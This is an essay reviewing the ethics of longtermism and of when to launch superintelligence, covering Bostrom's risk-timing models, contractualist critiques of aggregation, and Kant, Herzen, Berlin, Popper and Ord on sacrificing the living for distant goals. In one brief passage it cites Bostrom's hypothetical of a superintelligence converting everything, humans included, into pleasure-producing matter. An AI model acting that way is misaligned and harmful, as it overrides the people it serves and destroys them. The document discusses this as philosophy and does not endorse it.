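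Bostrom also considers that extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately. He models this caution with a standard formula from economics, using estimates from health research of how people value length of life. Including this caution moves the date later again. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

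| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also make life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also make extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Under all these assumptions, a society that starts at a 50% risk should wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance that everybody dies.

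Bostrom says these changes do not overturn the basic result. That is fair when safety research makes good progress, but less so when it is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch now. Adding the discount rate changes this to a 29-year wait, doubling the quality of life then changes it back to an immediate launch, and making extra years worth less changes it to a wait of 4.4 years. Relying on the model for a date in this case requires confidence in assumptions that nobody can check yet.

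Commenters also complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary and that a larger one would always favour launching. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", but denied that a larger one would decide the question in the fuller models. Under his formulas, with a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life after the launch would not justify launching immediately if the risk were above about 34%. When life after the launch is that good, people care most about reaching it, and waiting improves their chances.

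### A short pause at the end

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Bostrom draws no precise line between AGI and superintelligence, but he distinguishes having such a system from launching it at full scale. He expects safety research to speed up between having the system and launching it, because researchers will be able to test the actual system and get its help, and then to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

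In one of his scenarios, AGI arrives in five years, and the risk of launching it falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk. Five years of ordinary research would lower this to 39%, and another 1.3 years of work on the finished system would lower it to 20%, when launching becomes the best choice in the model. The best pause would be about nine months if the risk today were 20%, and five years if it were 95%.

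When the decision-maker can also bring AGI forward, doing so is often optimal in the model. Bostrom sums up the advice, to reach AGI quickly and then take time before launching it, as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the 50% case, the best policy is for AGI to arrive immediately and be launched after a pause of 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 26%, but the launch would come five years sooner.

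The best pause also depends on how fast people are dying. If death rates dropped to those of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the best pause in the 50% case would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. If the first AGI systems made the world more dangerous, perhaps by helping people build weapons, the pause would generally shrink. One commenter objected that the paper never estimates the probability that medicine will substantially extend life in the next few decades without superintelligence. That probability matters a great deal to people in their thirties, who could wait for such advances. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, though he notes that it has been slow so far.

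Another version of the model adds safety tests. The decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is and treats seven starting risks, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. A test takes place each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. In the five-year scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately and later safety work goes faster, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the average risk. As Bostrom says, testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

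All this assumes that somebody can choose the date and carry out that choice. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early to be useful, drive the work into secret military projects, or become a permanent ban, in which case everyone now alive would die at about the ages people die now. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up. But when he wrote, he thought any lead was only a few months. One critic on the forum replied that many items on the list describe a pause that fails, which is a reason to design one well but doesn't show that pressing ahead is safer.

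### Which of the living would gain

Averaging over everyone alive hides conflicts between them. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year wait, and someone whose life is miserable has less to lose if the launch goes wrong. A healthy and comfortable 20-year-old has more reason to wait until it is safer. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, would therefore tend to favor launching earlier than the times in the tables, although Bostrom does not calculate how much earlier.

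This depends on who counts as badly off. If a person who has lived for about 70 years has had a full life, the old have little more to gain, while a failed launch could deprive the young of most of their lives. The best launch date would then be significantly later. Bostrom rejects the idea of a full life. He thinks extra years in old age seem unappealing mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost independence, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

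The prioritarian argument also assumes that the poor and the sick would get the new treatments. A commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got them. If each gained 1,360 years, the average life expectancy of people alive now would rise by about four hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. Bostrom's paper leaves out the distribution of benefits, except for questions tied to the launch date.

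Others pointed out that a bad launch could be worse than death. A small group that controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model has only two outcomes, a long life for everyone or immediate death for everyone. Adding a third outcome, worse than death, would lower the risk worth accepting.

### What existing people want

Dangerous heart surgery risks only the patient's life, whereas launching superintelligence would also endanger the patient's children and friends and, if it failed, end any hope of grandchildren. Häggström thinks the model wrongly measures people's well-being while ignoring most of their preferences. He predicts that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He considers it paternalistic to answer that people are confused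 about their own interests, and he rejects such paternalism when it means a 95% chance that everyone dies. He would also require the consent of most of humanity.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point on LessWrong, arguing that a sum of healthy years of life leaves out other things many people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, or a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and his paper concludes that the two may roughly cancel. He thought AI could help people understand the world, which few understand very well now. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had put off.

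That last answer is not convincing. The people who want humanity to survive are alive now, so a view focused on existing people could count their wish without giving any weight to possible people. The claim that family ties cancel out is also incomplete, since it covers only relatives who are alive now. Häggström points out that his concern for future generations falls outside the analysis.

People disagree about how strong such concerns are. One commenter thought them weak, citing falling birth rates, slow action on climate change, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Habryka replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on amenities for current citizens. None of this evidence measures how much of their own life expectancy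 people would give up to make human survival more likely, which is the relevant question here.

Another commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model to see what would happen if people alive now gave up a tenth of their life expectancy. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the purely self-interested choice is to launch after eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, the launch can wait for 11 years, which reduces the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. For every combination of risk and progress in Bostrom's basic table, a 10% sacrifice delays the launch by at least four years, and often by 10 to 20. A 50% sacrifice delays it by at least 28 years. The sacrifice achieves nothing if safety research makes no progress.

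The test suggests that the case for hurrying holds only if people care almost exclusively about themselves and others now living. Still, the sacrifice is larger than "a tenth" suggests. At the death rate the model assumes, about a quarter of the people alive today would die during an 11-year wait, compared with fewer than 2% during eight months. In reality, most of them would be old or ill. Their deaths look like a modest loss only because everyone else gets a better chance of living for centuries.

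Critics also objected to how the paper presents its standpoint. Habryka compared it to advising someone who does not want to die and does not mind killing others to avoid it. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he wrote, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Häggström sees the paper's statement that it covers only existing people as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless advice while disowning it. He thinks philosophers are responsible for which analysis they publish first, especially if there may be no time for the second.

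Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from a view they do not fully accept. "Astronomical Waste" did the same for the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments decide. He also noted that his paper says its analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. It does, but the next sentence offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical implication, and the conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only if nobody but existing people counts. A reader in a hurry could easily take the paper as advice to speed up.

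### Growth against extinction

Economists have studied a similar gamble in which the main prize is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, Charles Jones considers a utilitarian planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

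For example, suppose AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in that year, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of death then equals the gain from 10% more consumption. Suppose this ratio starts at six. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, the ratio reaches ten after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

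When Jones lets AI reduce death rates as well, the planner accepts a much greater total risk, because extra money is worth less to people who are already rich, but they still want to go on living. This fits Bostrom's result that the tolerable risk is very high if superintelligence stops ageing and much lower if it adds only 20 years of life. So people who care only about those now alive, and who expect AI to bring wealth but not to lengthen lives much, have good reason to be cautious.

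*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching superintelligence with other existential threats that it could protect us from, such as engineered diseases. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Actors who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. They might launch sooner, at a level of risk that is worth taking for them but not for humanity as a whole.

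## The case from what each individual can claim

Greaves and MacAskill add up benefits to everyone who may ever live, and Bostrom averages life expectancy over everyone alive now. On either method, some people's gains can make up for other people's deaths if the gains are large or numerous enough. Many moral philosophers reject this way of deciding what we owe one another. They think we must be able to justify an act to each person separately.

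The best-known theory of this kind is the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and they may not pool their objections. We compare one person's objection with another's, and the strongest single objection usually prevails.

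In Scanlon's example, Jones is stuck under equipment in a television transmitter room and getting painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. With enough viewers, their total annoyance could outweigh an hour of agony, but many people think we should free Jones however many are watching. Contractualists explain this judgment by saying that each viewer loses only a little enjoyment, and nobody suffers the sum of all the annoyance.

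Less strict views, known as partially aggregative, allow weaker claims to add up against a stronger one if they are close enough to it in strength. Ten people facing paralysis can then outweigh one facing death, but no number of people with headaches can.

### A tiny chance for each person

Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic programme would cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 2.2 million. Suppose that funding it means one child goes without a treatment that would lower her risk of dying by 80 percentage points, from 90% to 10%. The programme lowers any one person's risk by 0.000045 points. If death would be about equally bad for each of them, her claim is 1.8 million times as strong as anyone else's. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, the programme saves about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ lives in expectation, but a strict contractualist compares individual claims without adding them together, and so would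 treat the child.

These are ex ante claims, which depend on how an option changes a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. The comparison is generous to future people, because it counts extinction as a loss to people who would then never exist. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), the philosopher Emma Curran also sets aside the non-identity problem and assumes that future people have claims just as we do.

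In Curran's example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. In expectation it would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment. But the treatment would give each of the ten patients near-certain survival, while the research would reduce each person's risk of death by one in two million.

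Strict contractualists must choose the patients. To see whether partially aggregative views require the same choice, Curran uses her Sacrifice Test, under which a smaller claim counts against a larger one only if its holder could permissibly refuse to give it up to spare the other person. If Harry sees a child choking across a road, and crossing carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident, most people think he must cross. If they are right, tiny risks of death do not count against near-certain death, and adding them up to outweigh it is no more acceptable than adding up headaches.

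### Once the outcome is known

A longtermist might reply that somebody will die if we do nothing, even if we cannot yet say who. This reply takes the ex post perspective, which considers the claims of whoever turns out to gain or lose. If each of the 100 million people faced an independent risk, about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could then tell the ten patients that he had let them die to save about 50 others.

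In Curran's example, however, the risks are linked. The catastrophe kills either everyone in the country or nobody, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. The research has a 1-in-2-million chance of saving 100 million people, and otherwise makes no difference. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million claims almost to nothing. Arthur cannot justify himself to the patients by pointing to people who would have died, because there would almost certainly have been none.

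*Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Moreno, 2022) illustrates the difference with two groups of 1,000 people. One group is on a ship, and we can lower the ship's chance of sinking by 0.1 percentage points. The other has a disease, and we can lower each patient's chance of dying by the same amount. Both actions save one life in expectation, but the chance of saving anybody is 0.1% on the ship and more than 60% among the patients. Moreno thinks extinction and misaligned AI are like the ship.

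If a bednet costs $5 and it takes $4,000 to save a life, each net lowers a child's risk of dying by about 1 in 800. That gives each child a fairly weak ex ante claim, but a donor who buys 80,000 nets can expect to save about 100 children. A donor who gives the same $400,000 to AI safety can't expect anything similar.

Philosophers disagree about which perspective is right. Johann Frick defends the ex ante perspective by comparing two vaccines for a million children who will all die without one. The first fails 10,000 of them at random, while the second protects everyone except 10,000 known carriers of a gene, whom it kills. The death toll is the same, but the second seems worse because it condemns particular children. On the other side, Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a pill that would make a million people nauseous and save the one among them who would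 otherwise die. If each would rather run a one-in-a-million risk of death than feel sick, nobody has an ex ante claim to the pill, yet without it somebody will die. Curran's argument does not depend on which perspective is right, since most attempts to prevent extinction generate weak claims from both.

### What the argument from high stakes assumes

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, objects that the stakes-sensitivity argument assumes aggregation. The idea that very high stakes create a duty sounds right when we think of lying to a murderer to save ten people. But each of those ten has a much stronger claim to be saved than the murderer has to hear the truth, so we don't need to add their claims together. Heikkinen asks us to imagine that we could prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe by leaving one person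 to die. The total benefit could be enormous, but leaving the person to die would still seem wrong.

Greaves and MacAskill's reply about voting and just wars does not answer this. As Heikkinen says, small benefits can give us a duty when nothing more important counts against them. If voting meant leaving someone to die, we ought to save that person instead of voting.

Reliable ways of helping the far future face the same difficulty. In another of Heikkinen's examples, Lisa can spend $1 million either on saving one person's life or on a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over several centuries. Heikkinen suggests that ensuring human survival may be like funding the foundation, because coming into existence may benefit a person less than escaping extreme poverty does, even if vastly more people would benefit. But this comparison omits the people an extinction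 event would kill, whose claims would be as strong as anyone's.

Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue against limits on aggregation. If they tried to accommodate those limits, hardly any of their present projects would qualify, because the large benefits these projects offer future people are very uncertain and the reliable benefits are small.

### The price of refusing to add

There are good arguments against such limits. Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. A government can either remove the danger or treat one dying patient, Donald. Removing the danger saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and most people think governments should prepare for disasters even if that leaves some patients worse off. But the citizens' risks are linked, so contractualism seems to favour Donald.

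Curran suggests judging a programme of disaster prevention as a whole. If a government protected 2,000 cities from separate dangers of this size, it would have about a 63% chance of saving at least one city, and with 6,000 cities the chance would be 95%. Curran doubts that any practical number of far-future projects could reach odds that high. Greaves and MacAskill's own figures for pandemics support this doubt, since even a set of programmes that removed the danger completely would give each person only a 1-in-22,000 claim.

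Curran also suggests that we know how to prevent many natural disasters from killing people. Earthquake-resistant buildings work, and an earthquake will happen over a long enough period. Waiting longer does not make us any surer that a far-future project will succeed.

Neither suggestion fully solves the problem. If we compare claims strictly one by one, the certain rescue of one person still takes priority over a disaster programme that is 70% likely to save lives. And if we justify the programme as a whole, it could include a useless project and still be justifiable. Curran concedes that the argument can be read as a case against contractualism, and suspects that no theory can both support saving the one person and let us attend to catastrophic risks.

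In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen finds the strict ex ante view extremely implausible, since it would have us save one identified patient instead of vaccinating billions of people against a deadly disease. This is a strong objection. An ex post contractualist can choose the vaccine, because the risks are separate and the vaccine will save real people.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that any plausible theory must explain why ordinary moral limits relax when, say, a natural disaster threatens millions. Moreno answers on behalf of a very strict view, derived from John Taurek, on which saving five people is no better than saving one, because there is nobody for whom it is better. The version Moreno defends would toss a coin between the five and the one, which many readers will find harder to accept than anything in longtermism. Moreno argues that catastrophes are especially bad because of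 how much each victim loses. People might also agree in advance to rescue larger groups, since this improves everyone's chances. But people alive now would have no reason to make such an agreement with all future people, because they already know they belong to the smaller group.

Frick gives a more moderate answer, treating the strongest individual claim as only part of what makes an act right, so that a large enough total benefit can outweigh it. Heikkinen accepts this, and so, in an example where a donor chooses between giving cash to about a thousand poor households and funding AI research, has to stipulate that the research is not overwhelmingly better in expectation. Someone who held Frick's view and believed Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for AI safety would probably have to agree with them about the donation.

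### When AI is a large risk to the living

Curran says the claims in Arthur's case are weak because the research changes the risk so little, not because the risk was small to begin with. Such changes are usually small because we have limited control over the far future. AI could be an exception if the catastrophe might happen within a few years and governments could do a lot to prevent it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone this decade, and an international agreement would halve it. The agreement would raise everyone's chance of survival by five percentage points. The child's treatment would raise hers by 80, sixteen times as much, so a strict contractualist would still choose the treatment. On a partially aggregative view, we have to ask whether Harry must accept a 1-in-20 chance of death to save the choking child. Few people would say he must, so the claims of the eight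 billion people alive count against the child's and can be added up, to 400 million lives in expectation. This view therefore strongly favours the agreement, which would also benefit the child.

Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion safety programme cuts the risk by only 1 in 100,000. Harry should probably cross the road at those odds, so Curran's result still holds for a programme of that size. The threshold must lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20, but the Sacrifice Test does not determine where. A treaty might therefore pass the test when a private donation fails it.

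The ex post verdict is less clear, because there is still a 95% chance that the agreement saves nobody. The claims now pass the Sacrifice Test, but Curran's objection that Arthur cannot reasonably expect to save a life would still apply. Moreno accepts that people who refuse to aggregate can support work on extinction risks if it is likely enough to succeed.

In this example, the claims of people alive now are enough to justify the agreement. Curran says that in such cases the short-term benefit provides the justification, whatever the project does for the far future. The same reasoning would not justify spending on risk reductions too small to matter much to any one living person.

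Requiring justification to each person gives less protection against a reckless launch of superintelligence. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 20-year-old who would otherwise live for 60 more years would gain life expectancy from launching at any risk below about 96%, and an older person would gain at even higher risks. If prospects are measured only in expected years of life, nobody in that model has an ex ante complaint against a launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone. To object, they would have to appeal to something else, such as their right to refuse the gamble or their hopes for their children.

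### A better future that nobody has to create

Mogensen thinks non-identity is a more serious obstacle to deontic longtermism than tiny claims. In his main example, Hiroko has an infection and will have a blind child if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Most people think she ought to wait, assuming that blindness makes a life go less well. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better but argues that it may not be obligatory.

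Hiroko would be permitted to have the blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and she would be permitted to have no child even when she could have a sighted one. It is then hard to explain why she may not have the blind child when she could have the sighted one. Mogensen finds none of the usual explanations satisfactory, though he does not regard the argument as a proof. If Hiroko may make this choice once, she could presumably make it any number of times, so the total loss could be arbitrarily large without her ever having a duty to wait.

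Mogensen's explanation is that some reasons can justify an act without requiring it. You may break a promise to have lunch with a friend in order to save a stranger's life at great risk to yourself. You may also stay at home playing video games when the only alternative is to take that risk. But you may not break the promise just to play video games. Saving the stranger therefore justifies breaking the promise, but you aren't required to do it. On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the happiness of a possible future person gives us a reason of this kind. Axiological longtermism could then be true while deontic longtermism is false, at least for efforts to make future lives better.

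This view protects the living less than it might seem to. Mogensen says it permits a couple to have a happy child even if this burdens their existing children or the environment. A donor who funds AI safety instead of bednets could offer a similar justification and point to far more happy lives. The view doesn't require the donor to put the future first, but it also doesn't show that doing so wrongs anyone alive. On another version Mogensen describes, miserable lives do create requirements, so we might still have a duty to prevent a future full of suffering.

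### Duties and ties

Someone could accept all the arguments so far and still hold that people in different centuries matter equally. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, denies that we should care equally about far-future people and our contemporaries, on the grounds that equal concern would make our own lives less authentic and less meaningful. The argument assumes that we know very little about what will make far-future people's lives go well. We can hardly share the projects of someone living 100,000 years from now in the way we can share a friend's.

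This is more convincing for friendship and culture than for basic needs. We don't have to understand people's way of life to know that constant pain would be bad for them, so we could still care about sparing them a cruel AI regime. Riedener concludes that the argument undermines at least the strongest versions of longtermism, but that we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now.

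Concern for a meaningful life also seems to apply less to governments. A health ministry, for example, has no friendships to neglect for the sake of the far future, although the people who fund it do. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) argue in *Longtermist political philosophy* that the standard case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action.

*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) defends the unpopular view that some duties, including the duty to save people, are stronger simply because those people are closer to us in time. On this view, a child dying today would have a stronger claim to be saved than a child dying of the same illness in the year 3000. But if claims add up, those of people in the far future could still carry most of the total weight, even after a very large discount.

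The philosopher Charlotte Unruh argues against a moral duty to make the future go best. Someone who agrees with her can still accept narrower duties to future people, such as a duty not to leave them a ruined climate.

In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) tries to explain how we can have such duties to people who do not exist yet. Floris argues that "expected persons", those who are sufficiently likely to exist, already have moral status and rights against us. We respect a dead woman's wishes because they were hers, so a person need not exist now to limit what we may do. Suppose we ignore climate change for trivial benefits, and a later generation solves the problem before it hurts anyone 2,000 years from now. Floris thinks we have still wronged the people of that distant time, because we ignored their claims when we acted. Floris thinks this holds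 despite the non-identity problem, because we owe respect to whoever will exist and need not know which individuals they will be.

Floris gives expected persons a lower status than people alive now. Floris argues that we value expected persons only because we value actual persons, and that when one thing matters for the sake of another, it matters less. That step is open to doubt, since the people we expect will be full persons by the time our choices affect them. Floris replies that they will have equal status then but do not have it yet.

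Distant future people can sometimes come before the living, despite their lower status. Their interest in avoiding severe climate damage outweighs our interest in trivial benefits. But if the money for preventing that damage would otherwise feed people who are going hungry today, and the interests on both sides are equally weighty, Floris thinks we should feed the hungry. Floris concludes that strong longtermism is false but that the far future can still be a key moral priority. Neither climate case varies the number of people on each side. If individual claims are not added together, the hungry come first however many future people are expected, but if they are, a large enough future population could still outweigh the hungry.

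## The case against sacrificing the living for a distant goal

The worry that people alive now might spend their lives on a future they will never see is much older than longtermism. Kant raised it about history as a whole in his 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*. He thought a single life was too short to develop human reason fully, so each generation must pass on what it has learned. He found it "strange" that earlier generations seem to toil only for later ones, putting up a building that only the last will be lucky enough to live in.

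In "Idea for a Universal History", Kant found it puzzling that earlier generations work for the benefit of later ones, but he did not count this against progress. He thought it necessary, because individuals die and the species goes on. He also did not think anyone was sacrificing anyone else, because people bring about this progress without intending to. They pursue their own aims, often against each other, and their quarrels gradually push them towards better laws. Later in the essay, though, he says that we cannot be indifferent even to the most remote age our species may reach, and that our own intelligent action may bring the happy time sooner. Once people can hasten the goal on purpose, somebody has to decide how much the present generation should give up for it, and the people who bear the loss can hold the decision-maker responsible.

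McCloughan (2003), in *Kant's Theory of Progress*, calls the complaint "chronological unfairness". Kant's former pupil Herder had already attacked one of its premises in 1774. As McCloughan explains, Herder held that every society has its own standard of happiness and can meet it. If so, earlier peoples were never merely working for the benefit of later ones.

The phrase "chronological unfairness" comes from the Russian writer Alexander Herzen. The philosopher John Rawls took it from an essay by the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin and discussed it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), alongside Kant's remark. Rawls thought the feeling of unfairness was natural but misplaced. He argued that we can do things for posterity but posterity can do nothing for us, and since nobody can change that, it is neither just nor unjust. He did think the amount a generation saves for its successors can be unjust.

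Rawls looks for a fair rate of saving by asking what people would agree to if they did not know which generation they belonged to. He thinks they would ask little of poor generations and more of rich ones, and would let net saving stop once a society had secured just institutions, which he believes does not require great wealth. He criticised utilitarianism because it might demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations to benefit later ones that will be much better off. Longtermist plans are open to the same criticism, since people in a flourishing civilisation spread across the galaxy would presumably be far better off than we are.

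But Rawls's limit applies to making later people richer. A generation that lets just institutions collapse fails to pass on even what it received, and Rawls would hold it to a stricter standard. His theory helps less with extinction, because it assumes that later generations will exist.

During a pause in AI development, some people would die waiting for cures that superintelligence would have brought. They would be rather like Kant's builders, who work on a house that only later generations will live in, except that the pause may also have saved them from an earlier catastrophe.

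### Herzen's caryatids

The best-known image of the living as a means to progress comes from Herzen's *From the Other Shore*, a book about the failed European revolutions of 1848. Its opening chapter is a conversation between a disappointed young idealist and an older sceptic. The young man says that all he has left is faith in the future, and that long after his generation is dead, someone will build a comfortable house for others on the ground it cleared.

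The sceptic asks whom we are working for, if progress is the goal. He compares progress to Moloch, a god who demands human sacrifice and tells the exhausted workers that everything will be fine on Earth after they die. He asks the young man whether he really wants to condemn people alive today to be caryatids, the carved women who hold up parts of Greek temples, supporting a floor for others to dance on. He says that an infinitely distant goal is a trap, and that workers need something closer, such as their wages or pleasure in the work.

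Berlin made this passage famous in English and took it as Herzen's own view. In a 1979 essay in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Herzen attacked anyone who defended killing thousands today by promising happiness to millions later. *The Invisible Future* (2025), an essay on a personal blog, shares Berlin's opinion of such promises but doubts that Herzen did. It points out that the speaker who objects to caryatids also predicts a revolution that will destroy the old society as the volcano destroyed Pompeii, killing the innocent with the guilty. He thinks each generation is complete in itself and takes this as a reason not to mourn when one perishes. Togawa's Japanese study of the book, *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, also warns against treating this sceptical speaker as Herzen.

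Herzen's writing in his own voice is better evidence. Parthé (2014), in *Vivos voco*, cites diary entries from the early 1840s in which Herzen calls neglect of the present the height of foolishness. She also cites a letter of January 1848 in which he says that nobody should use the past or the future to bar the way to the present. She thinks he stated his beliefs most clearly when he wrote that "the goal of history is the present". So Berlin was right that Herzen refused to treat one generation as a step towards another. It is less clear that Herzen drew Berlin's conclusion about revolutionary violence in 1848, although by 1869 he was warning a close friend about its dangers.

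The sceptic also says he would not mind if history ended tomorrow. If a comet hit the Earth, he thinks the death of the whole human race would be no more absurd than the death of one man. The young man is horrified, and most people who like the caryatid image would probably side with him. They think the living matter for their own sake, but they would also think it terrible if nobody came after us. They therefore have to explain how much the living should give up to make sure somebody does.

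### Uncertain goals and unlimited prices

In his 1979 essay, Berlin also objects that the distant goal may never arrive, while the suffering it is supposed to justify is certain. On its own, this objection only reduces how much suffering the goal could justify. Longtermists already multiply the value of the goal by the probability of success, and with 10²⁴ future lives at stake, a very small probability is enough to outweigh almost any harm to people alive today. Ruling out plans that make the living suffer for a distant goal requires either a reason to distrust the probabilities or a moral objection that holds even when success is likely.

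In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address, Popper begins with the thought that an action is rational only if it serves some end. A utopian planner concludes that politics must start from a picture of the ideal society. But science cannot choose between ultimate ends, so people who want different ideal societies disagree much as followers of different religions do. Reaching the goal will also take a long time, and if people change their minds about it on the way, the sacrifices already made may have led nowhere. The planner therefore has a motive to silence anyone who wants something else. Popper recommends fighting definite evils such as poverty, disease and war instead. He thinks people can agree about these more easily, because those who suffer from them can describe them.

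Popper's moral objection applies however planners behave. He says that nobody may treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the happiness of later ones, no matter how great that happiness is or how many generations enjoy it. Greaves and MacAskill's case depends on those quantities. But Popper gives little support for ignoring them. He says that all generations pass away and have an equal right to be considered, and a total utilitarian can agree and still add up everyone's good, counting each person's equally.

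Popper also argues that anyone who sacrifices the present for the future would have to sacrifice that future for a later one, and so on until humanity dies out. Longtermists who worry about extinction have a fairly good answer. They usually think the danger is unusually high now and that, if we get through it, later generations will not have to make the same effort. If the danger never falls, Popper's regress is a problem for them, and the expected future is also much shorter than their calculations assume.

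In *On the pursuit of the ideal*, Berlin (1988) emphasizes what a perfect goal can excuse. If some plan would make humanity just, happy and harmonious for ever, no sacrifice could be too great. He takes up the saying about breaking eggs to make an omelette, and observes that the eggs get broken and people acquire the habit of breaking them, but the omelette never appears. He also thinks a perfect society is impossible in principle, because great goods such as liberty and equality conflict. Yet he allows that coercion and sacrifice may be justified for a short-term purpose when people's situation is desperate enough.

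Popper and Berlin warn against different kinds of plans. Popper's planner turns violent because he has a blueprint for an ideal society and cannot tolerate people who reject it. Berlin is concerned with sacrificing people for a goal that seems so valuable that any present sacrifice looks small in comparison. A movement could avoid the first danger by refusing to describe an ideal society and still face the second.

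### What longtermists say they are aiming at

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses "cosmic endowment" for the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach. The term implies that leaving these resources unused would be a loss, but it doesn't settle what anyone should do with them. Bostrom doesn't want today's programmers to make that choice. He considers building an AI that would work out what humanity would want after much more thought, and proposes that anyone developing superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals.

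Bostrom considers a superintelligence that does whatever is morally best. If pleasure is all that matters, it might convert everything within reach, including us, into matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. He would rather set aside the Milky Way for humans and let the AI have the rest. That would still leave about a hundred billion galaxies, so sparing us would barely reduce the pleasure the AI aims to create.

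The same reasoning would protect present people against many sacrifices once a superintelligence is safely in place, because the bigger the endowment, the smaller the share needed to treat everyone alive generously. It gives them no protection before then, because their money, freedom and safety may all affect the chance of securing the endowment, and a small change in that chance is worth more in the calculation than everything they have.

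In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides humanity's task into three stages. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then enter a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best. Finally, it would fulfil its potential. Ord does not say what that final stage would look like, because he thinks people should decide that during the long reflection.

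For Ord, the ultimate aim of the reflection is a final answer about the best future for humanity, either the true answer or the one people would converge on after ideal reflection. If they cannot converge, he would look for the best compromise between the remaining views. He adds that we can act before the reflection is finished, as long as we are confident enough in the broad direction before each step that might be irreversible. Ord would therefore keep options open for a long time, but mainly to choose well among them later. Berlin would probably have doubted that a final answer exists.

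Popper's planner silences people because he already knows the goal, whereas during Ord's long reflection nobody would know it, and open disagreement would be part of the method. The economist Robin Hanson nevertheless thinks the long reflection is a terrible idea. In a 2021 blog post, he objected that keeping everyone from taking irreversible steps for so long would require something like a strong world government, which might never give up its power. If the long reflection lasted a thousand years and forbade anyone to settle other solar systems, people who wanted to leave in the second century would have to stay for the sake of a conclusion they would not live to hear. This burden is much milder than a revolutionary terror, but it would still be imposed on some generations for the benefit of later ones.

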